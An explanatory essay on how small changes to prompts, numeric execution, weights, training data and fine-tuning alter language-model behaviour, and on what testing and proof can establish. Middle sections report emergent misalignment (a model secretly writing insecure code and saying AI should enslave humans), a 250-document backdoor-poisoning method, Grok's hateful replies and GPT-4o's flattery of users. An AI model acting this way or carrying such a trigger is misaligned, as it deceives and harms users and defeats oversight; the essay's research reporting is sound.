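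Changing the tone had the largest effect, but it is also the change for which it is hardest to show that the meaning stayed the same. A language model rewrote the messages to change their tone, and the dramatic versions were 10 to 15 per cent longer than the originals. A rewritten message might make a symptom sound more severe, and a doctor might reasonably treat a patient's anxiety as relevant. The typing errors and spaces had smaller effects, but these are easier to interpret because a simple program inserted them. All four models are now old, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

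### Are newer and larger models less sensitive?

A newer model can be less sensitive to some kinds of prompt change but more sensitive to others. Over the four kinds that Romanou and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B lost an average of 4.2 points, compared with 5.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model of the same size. The newer model lost less when prompts had padding or additions, but slightly more when words were damaged.

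Xu and colleagues concluded that newer models cope better with changed mathematics problems. Their results for OpenAI's models support this, since adding an irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 points and GPT-5's by only 0.9. For Qwen, the result depends on how the loss is measured. Xu and colleagues used relative losses and judged Qwen 3.5 more robust than Qwen 3, but Qwen 3.5 lost more in percentage points. With new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, its average accuracy fell by 9.7 points, compared with 6.8 for Qwen 3.

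Newer models are not clearly better at handling typing errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and the newer GPT-5.4's by 9.3, while swapped letters lowered them by 6.0 and 5.0. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its losses grew to 14.7 and 8.7 points. These models were tested on samples of only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

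Model size doesn't reliably predict sensitivity to prompt changes either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten models with between 1.0 and 7.6 billion weights and found that the gap between the best and worst prompts did not tend to shrink as models grew. Over a wider range of sizes, Llama's average loss fell from 11.5 points at 8 billion weights to 5.7 at 70 billion. Qwen 3's rose from 4.6 points at 4 billion to 6.6 at 8 billion, then fell to 3.6 at 32 billion. Xu and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-OSS models lost less.

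Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found less sensitivity in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But they measured how much an edit changes the influence of particular combinations of words on the score of the right answer. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched a model's choice of the animal that does not lay eggs from dogs to chickens. More often, the influences changed but the answer did not. In the cases they plotted where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the important influences were still unstable. As with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, intermediate values can change a great deal while the result stays the same, so a fall in this measure does not necessarily mean that fewer answers change.

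As models get stronger, their worst answer across rewordings of a question seems to improve more slowly than their average answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program that rewrites factual questions without changing their meaning. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single rewritten version, but for many questions that they had answered correctly, they still got at least one of five versions wrong. The program was trained to find wordings that expose inconsistency, much as adversarial examples are found by deliberate search, so ordinary users will meet such failures less often.

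Average sensitivity to formatting and irrelevant text is therefore probably falling, though unevenly. Worst-case sensitivity persists, and nobody seems to have run the same test on enough generations of models to show whether it is falling too. Gaps in recent models are mostly far below 76 points, but they come from different tests. Romanou and colleagues also found that combining two prompt changes could still cut Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark by as much as 45 per cent.

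### Three lines of instructions for Grok

A company that runs a chatbot places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, so it can change part of the prompt for all its users at once. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing these instructions can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, published extremist replies after a change in its instructions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the surrounding software late on 7 July, Pacific time, unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

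Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account of how it found the cause. The company ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three instructions in the prompt. One was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering. The last was to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information from the post. According to xAI, these instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce what users had expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

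The three lines had this effect with only 55 words, but they changed the prompt's meaning a great deal. When a post is hateful, an instruction to match its tone amounts to an instruction to write a hateful reply. The case is therefore more like adding "not" than adding a space, and it is poor evidence that language models react wildly to trivial edits. It also resembles the CrowdStrike and Google failures, in which new data reached every machine almost at once.

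xAI stressed, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The model's weights had indeed not changed. But the instructions never mentioned hate speech, and a different model might have matched a user's tone without going that far. The ablations, as xAI described them, show that the three lines were needed for the behaviour, not that they would produce it in any model.

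## What happens when a model or its execution changes slightly?

A company can also keep a prompt the same and change something else, such as the machine that runs the model, the weights or the training. Some of these changes are so small that they happen without anyone deciding to make them.

### Adding numbers in a different order

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because the computer may have to round after every step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

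Language models often run in 16-bit formats, which round coarsely. One of them, BF16, has only seven fraction bits, compared with 23 in single precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, slightly more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding them first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, it rounds back to 1 after each addition, and the total is 1. In single precision, both orders give the same result.

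Each layer of a large model adds up thousands of products. The model usually runs on a GPU, a chip that divides such work among many cores. When a server processes many requests together, each core can calculate whole sums. When there are only a few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum into parts, give each part to a different core and combine the results. This changes the order of addition, so the batch size (the number of requests processed together) can alter the last digits of the results for each request. The order can also vary with the type and number of GPUs.

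A language model's answers can vary with the number of other people using the server. A user can't see that number, so the variation looks random to her, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes a popular explanation for the variation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. It quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues. Repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits each time, and the operations a language model normally uses to write text don't depend on which core finishes first.

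### One prompt, eighty answers

Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the first difference was only in wording. The lab did not report whether any later differences affected the facts.

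Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on correctness. They ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 settings that varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviations across these settings in BF16. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) |
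|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a difference has more chances to occur and spread. Part of the gap in length comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for these two models and 2,048 for the other two.

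The abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" understates the spread. The figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve results, which must therefore span at least 17.5 points. AIME'24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the same model must have solved at least six more problems in its best setting than in its worst. On the 500 problems of MATH500, over 90 per cent of this model's answers diverged at some point, but gains and losses largely cancelled out and its total score varied by only about one point.

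Rounding can reverse the ranking of two tokens even when their probabilities are several percentage points apart. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another setting, after the same text, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Rounding had moved each probability by about three percentage points.

### What it costs to get the same answer twice

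Engineers can prevent much of this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method slowed a server running a smaller model, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 short requests, although the lab had not fully optimised its software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method.

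Fixing the order in this way doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system that provides this guarantee by building every calculation from a single standard operation that multiplies and adds.

Another remedy is to calculate with more digits, so that rounding rarely changes which token scores highest. In single precision, only 2.2 per cent of the MATH500 answers diverged. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that single precision doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They therefore suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This needs 34 per cent less memory than full single precision and kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

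With either remedy, two tokens can still have nearly equal probabilities. Fixing the order only ensures that the model picks the same token each time, which may be the wrong one. Averaging over many randomly sampled answers may be a more useful way to measure how good a model is. The first model's average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points with 16 answers to each problem, and less than 0.4 points with 64.

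Rounding may matter more when a model learns from its own answers. In this kind of training, one program often generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training, but not when the lab made the two programs agree to the last bit or used a standard correction for the mismatch. The lab describes only one such experiment, so it is hard to say how common these collapses are.

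### Removing half the weights

A model can lose many of its weights with little effect. *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that sets at least half of a large model's weights to zero in one step, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining, including in a model with 175 billion weights. The method also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen if half the weights were removed at random.

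*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which models tolerated having 30 to 50 per cent of their weights removed (pruned) but deteriorated rapidly beyond a sharp threshold. A pruned model can also fail abruptly within a single answer. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned models that get stuck repeating the same words typically start doing so suddenly, and that replacing a few tokens where the repetition begins often prevents it.

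Storing weights in fewer bits changes nearly all of them at once. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of five models with roughly 7 billion weights, four remained fairly stable with 4-bit weights and the fifth, Orca2-7B, became much worse.

Rounding the values that pass between layers as well as the weights is riskier. *RUQuant* (2026) lists results for LLaMA2-7B with both in 4 bits. Under four earlier methods, average scores on a set of tests ranged from 44.5 to 60.6 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the 16-bit model.

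*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. When one model's intermediate values were rounded to 4 bits, its perplexity was 31,098 with simple rounding and 31.8 when the software "rotated" the values first.

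Rotation helps because a few intermediate values are often far larger than the rest. Suppose a list has 4,096 numbers, one of which is 1,000 while the rest are between 0 and 10. If 16 evenly spaced levels run from 0 to 1,000, they are about 67 apart, so every number except the 1,000 rounds to 0. Rotation mixes the numbers in a way that a later step can reverse. It can spread the 1,000 across the whole list, adding or subtracting only about 16 at each position, so the levels can be much closer together. Both methods use 4 bits, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much harm the rounding will do.

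### Removing a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced some of these huge intermediate values to individual weights. They set one such "super weight" in Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with that of removing the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
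|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight is in one of the first layers, where it multiplies a value that is already large. Because each layer adds its input to its output, the huge product passes through all the later layers. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to full stops, commas and words like "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. With the super weight removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Putting the huge value back by hand recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in some other way.

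The change was tiny both in the number of weights removed, one of about seven billion in Llama-7B, and in straight-line distance. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, apart from one super weight with a size of 1. Removing the super weight moves the model a distance of 1, while removing the half of the weights closest to zero moves it about 450. Removing the super weight still does far more damage because of the direction of the change, just as an attack on an image model does far more damage than random noise of the same size.

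None of this makes the network discontinuous in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy. Removing the super weight entirely ruins the model, but that is a large change relative to the weight's own value.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, using the weight positions Yu's team had published. Removing one to six weights raised perplexity from below 14 to more than 3,500 in all five. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 per cent of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3 per cent, though the scoring didn't require it to write a sensible sentence.

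In five other models, removing two of the largest weights had no measurable effect. But Subramanian and colleagues chose those weights by size, whereas Yu's method locates super weights by the huge values they produce. The experiment may therefore have missed super weights in those models.

Some newer designs may be less vulnerable. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several such models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when Wesel removed the candidate weights. Its three super weights were in experts that other researchers had already found to be crucial. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that such experts are few but occur in many open models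 of this type. Wesel's tests were small, and another search method might find super weights in the other models too.

Attackers who can alter a computer's memory may also be able to damage a network by flipping a few carefully chosen bits.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's weights, usually to teach it a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues showed that it can also change the model's behavior far outside that task. They first reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published the fuller study in January 2026.

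Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers chose the questions, these rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

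The control experiments help to show what caused the change. The effect did not appear after training on similar examples with secure code, or after training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative control, the examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and the effect did not appear there either. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, because it is wrong to secretly give bad code to someone who wants help but not to supply it to a teacher who asks for it.

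Other researchers have proposed related explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that resemble a character type, including a "toxic persona" that grew stronger in misaligned models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training.

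Erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model without such training. But that model answered every question with code, so they had to put their questions inside a program. They acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

Whether the change was small depends on how we measure it. If each of the 6,000 examples had about 500 tokens, the whole set had 3 million, and a model previously trained on 10 trillion tokens had already processed over three million times as much text. A rule that required new tests only after a large amount of extra training would miss a change like this. But the examples came last, and they all showed the same kind of conduct. A person who learned that an assistant had quietly sabotaged 6,000 pieces of work would consider that serious.

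The change was also gradual. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, and then gave steadily more probability to misaligned choices.

Such a gradual rise can look abrupt if someone records only the model's preferred answer. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer, and the bad answer's logit rises in four equal steps from 2 below the good answer's logit to 2 above it. The probability of the bad answer rises from 12 to 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent. Under greedy decoding, though, the model goes from never giving the bad answer to always giving it as soon as the logits cross.

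### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied small changes to the data from which a model first learns. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise.

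This worked for every size of model with 250 documents, but not with 100. The larger models were trained on proportionally more ordinary text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In these experiments, the number of documents predicted whether the attack worked much better than their share of the data did. People had expected an attacker to need a fixed share, which would have made large models harder to attack. A 13-billion-weight model is small by current standards, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

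A model can learn to react sharply to a small change in its input. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and similar phrases generally did not make it switch. The model acquired this behaviour more gradually, as it saw more of the documents used to teach it, and further training on ordinary text slowly weakened it.

These behaviours were narrow and are easy to detect once someone knows the phrase. The team also tested a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning, training a model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a phrase. Again, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the training data. None of the experiments shows that 250 documents could give a large model a complicated goal, or that the behaviour would survive all the training a commercial model later receives.

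### A reversed sign

A small error in the training program can affect every later update to the weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI describe such a case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to compare texts, trained one model to predict those preferences as a score, and then trained the language model GPT-2 to write texts that scored well. Someone reorganising the code accidentally reversed the sign of the score, so the training rewarded the texts people liked least.

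The same error also reversed the sign of a term meant to stop the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing, so the text remained fluent instead of turning into gibberish. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while the program ran and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

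Reversing a sign is a small change to a program, though the paper does not give the number of lines the faulty edit altered. The effect on the score was as large as possible, since a text that should have earned 5 points now earned −5. Flipping the sign bit of a stored number has much the same effect.

The sharp change in 2019 was in the training program's code, while the language model itself changed step by step. The discontinuity caused damage partly because nobody was watching. Anyone who had read the model's output during the night could have stopped the program before it finished.

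### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

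The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The company did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

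If that explanation is right, changes that are each too small to alter the outcome can alter it together. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer by 3 points and three new signals each favour a flattering one by 1.2. Adding one or two of the signals leaves the honest answer ahead, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.6. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem unless someone measured how much each one narrowed the lead.

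OpenAI did not disclose how many weights the update changed, how many examples it used or how much computing it needed, so outsiders can't say how small it was. It was small in the sense that the company treated it as one of a series of regular updates to an existing model.

Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. Flattery may have increased gradually during training, but users would still have experienced it as a jump, because they received only the finished version. Someone would have to run the same flattery test on the versions in between to find out whether the increase was gradual.

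## What can testing and change control establish?

A test shows what a system did in one case. To infer anything about other cases, the tester needs a reason to expect the same result. The usual reason is that they are close to the case tested, but in a discontinuous system, closeness doesn't justify that expectation.

Suppose an engineer has to show that a boiler's pressure stays at or below 100 units for every dial setting from 0 to 1,000. If she knows that the pressure never changes by more than twice the change in the setting (a Lipschitz constant of 2), a test that gives a pressure of 95 also shows that the pressure is safe at every setting within 2.5 of the one tested. If no test gives more than 95, 200 evenly spaced tests cover the whole dial. Without a known constant, each test covers only the setting tested. The hammer in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* needed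 only two tests for a similar reason.

### Ten thousand years of multiplication

Nearly two decades before that talk, Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calculated how long it would take to test every possible input to one circuit, which multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers in a computer at his university. Each number has $2^{27}$ possible values, so there are $2^{54}$ pairs, or about 18 million billion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra put the total at more than 10,000 years. A modern processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in seven months, but it could never test every pair of 64-bit numbers, which such processors also multiply.

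Dijkstra pointed out that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. Its users still need every multiplication to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will use. Dijkstra also thought sampling was unsatisfactory because it might leave whole classes of critical cases untested. If the circuit gave a wrong answer whenever the first number was 0, for example, it would fail on 134 million pairs, but only one pair in every 134 million. A tester who tried 3,000 random pairs would miss the fault 99.998 per cent of the time.

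This is the reasoning behind Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He concluded that people can establish a mechanism's correctness only by examining how it works inside. He added that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of a thousand components has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is 37 per cent.

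### What 3,000 tests can show

Parnas accepted most of this in the debate that Denning published, but he defended testing. He agreed that tests usually can't show that a program has no errors. He argued that well-designed statistical testing can still provide valuable information about how likely the program is to fail in use.

The simplest calculation of this kind is short. If a program fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, the probability that $n$ independent random tests all succeed is

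$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $n=3{,}000$, $(1-p)^n$ is 0.0497. A program that fails at least once in 1,000 uses would therefore pass all 3,000 tests less than 5 per cent of the time, so passing them all supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. In general, $n$ tests without a failure support a rate below about $3/n$ at the same confidence.

This calculation doesn't require continuity. It works as well for a hash function as for a thermometer, because it concerns the overall failure rate and not the result of any particular untested case. But the tests have to be a random sample of the cases that occur in use. Programs multiply by 0 quite often, so 3,000 multiplications taken from real programs would probably expose the faulty circuit that 3,000 random pairs of numbers would miss.

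A good program can also fail such a test. One that fails once in 2,000 uses meets the requirement, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. To allow for some failures, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the margin of error

$$d=z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the observed rate is 1 in 2,000, the margin has to be smaller than 1 in 2,000 for the total to stay below 1 in 1,000. That takes about 7,700 tests, and even then a program with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass only about half the time.

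The tester must also choose the number of tests in advance, because a tester who keeps going until she gets 3,000 successes in a row will eventually get them from almost any program that sometimes works. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the $3/n$ rule to conversations with a language-model agent. If 150 conversations pass without a new kind of situation, the rule suggests that fewer than 2 per cent of future conversations will contain one. The paper notes that the confidence level is only approximate if someone applies the rule after every conversation, and that the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes.

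An older method uses the number of kinds of failure seen only once to estimate the probability that the next session will contain a kind nobody has seen yet. If 1,000 sessions contain 40 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimate is 4 per cent. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that puts an upper limit on this probability. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, even if the developer checks the results after every test and stops at any time.

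They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10 per cent, which rules out only that more than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. Using a cheap automatic labeller for most of the checking reduced the reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

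The method assumes that once a developer has seen a failure and prepared for it, the repair works and causes no new problems. It also counts all failures equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to show up in tests could do unlimited damage.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

A failure once in 1,000 uses may be acceptable in a photo editor but not in an aircraft's controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure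 among 10,000 copies running at once.

One could instead repair a program repeatedly and extrapolate from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure.

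Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. With one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of a failure within an hour could be as high as 1 per cent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

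Testing can't settle whether three very reliable versions are independent. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as if they were independent. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no simultaneous failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions are independent. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly judged that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

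Proof can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that proves what it can about a program and tests the rest. In the paper's example, a safety monitor always gives the right answer for readings below 50, which make up 99.43 per cent of its inputs. The tool proves this in one step, then samples randomly from only the other 0.57 per cent. Supporting a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone takes three billion tests without a failure. This falls to three million if a proof covers all but a thousandth of the program's use, and to 3,000 if it covers all but a millionth.

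Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs, which is difficult at such low rates. If the unproved inputs are ten times as common as expected, the failure rate could be ten times the promised limit.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover a huge number of cases without any notion of distance between them. Dijkstra illustrated this with a chessboard missing two opposite corner squares. The remaining 62 squares have the same area as 31 dominoes, but 31 dominoes can't cover them. One could show this by trying every arrangement, but it is much quicker to notice that a domino always covers one white and one black square, while the board has unequal numbers of each because the missing corners have the same colour. The proof doesn't require examining any individual arrangement, so it doesn't matter whether neighbouring arrangements resemble each other.

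A proof about a program likewise shows that every run meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, but the specification can be wrong. Maarten van Emden, another of Dijkstra's critics in 1989, thought that proving all programs correct would remove only the minor part of the problem with software, because people often discover what they want only after running a program that does what they asked for. In 1985, Parnas had argued that long proofs that only their author reads may contain errors. He had also seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that proof relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

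The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Programmers can now prove properties of much larger systems, partly because computers check the proofs. A recent example is Cedar, a language that Amazon released in 2023 for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its developers wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved, for instance, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides the rules that permit it.

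The proofs apply to the model, but customers run a separate program, written in Rust for speed. The developers therefore check that the two give the same answers on randomly generated inputs. In 2024 they reported finding four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through various kinds of random testing. This supports Parnas's view in 1989 that engineers need both mathematics and tests. Neither method can show whether a customer's rules are sensible. If a customer writes a rule that lets every employee read the payroll, Cedar will apply it as written.

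Machine-checked proof is probably the best way to handle small edits. The checker accepts or rejects the proof for the new version, so nobody has to judge whether the edit was small. But writing proofs takes a lot of work, and few systems have a complete specification. In the same debate, William Scherlis recommended that programmers prove "small theorems about large systems" and use less reliable methods for the rest. Cedar's rule about forbidden requests is an example of such a theorem.

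### Isolation, old tests and staged release

Modular design isolates components so that an engineer can check them one at a time. Parnas doubted that this was enough for large systems, because people can't foresee all the conditions that arise when many well-understood parts interact.

A regression test repeats an old test after a change to check that what used to work still does. It is good at catching damage to existing functions but may never run the new code, as happened in several of the outages. Parnas said that even minor changes to military aircraft software require extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, and that bugs still turn up in battle.

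Strictly speaking, even a one-character edit ends the statistical guarantee, because the 3,000 successful tests were of a different program. The tester can still use those results if she knows which cases the edit can affect. If the changed code runs in only 2 per cent of uses and can't affect the others, 60 random tests of the affected uses without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 5 per cent in them, which adds at most one failure in 1,000 uses overall.

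In a staged release, a company sends a change to a few users first and rolls back, or restores the old version, if something goes wrong. The first users are in effect a random test, so the same arithmetic applies. A hundred machines are plenty if the change crashes every machine, but if it crashes one in 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the hundred will crash. Waiting longer helps with faults that take time to appear. Rolling back helps only if the harm is reversible, so it could have rescued a web service but not Ariane 5.

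| Remedy | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every case meets the specification | The specification is right, and the real program and machine match those in the proof |
| Isolation | A fault stays within one component | The boundary covers everything the components share |
| Regression tests | The cases tried still work | Those cases include whatever the change affects |
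| Staged release with rollback | The change did no visible harm to the first users | They resemble later users, harm appears quickly and the company can undo it |

### Testing learned models

Most of these methods are weaker for language models. Nobody has a complete specification of a good answer, so proofs cover only narrow properties, such as the distance from a given input within which a classifier's answer can't change. An update to the weights can affect the answer to any prompt, so testers can't skip some prompts on the assumption that they are unaffected. Testing therefore has to provide most of the evidence.

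Since harmless changes of wording can alter an answer, testers can write several equivalent prompts for each question and report both the average accuracy and the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. Two models with the same average can differ widely on the second figure. If a model always fails on the same 10 questions out of 100, both figures are 90 per cent. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing on each prompt also averages about 90 per cent, but with ten versions of each question it will answer only about 35 of the 100 correctly every time. The second figure can fall as testers add versions, so it means little unless they also report the number of versions.

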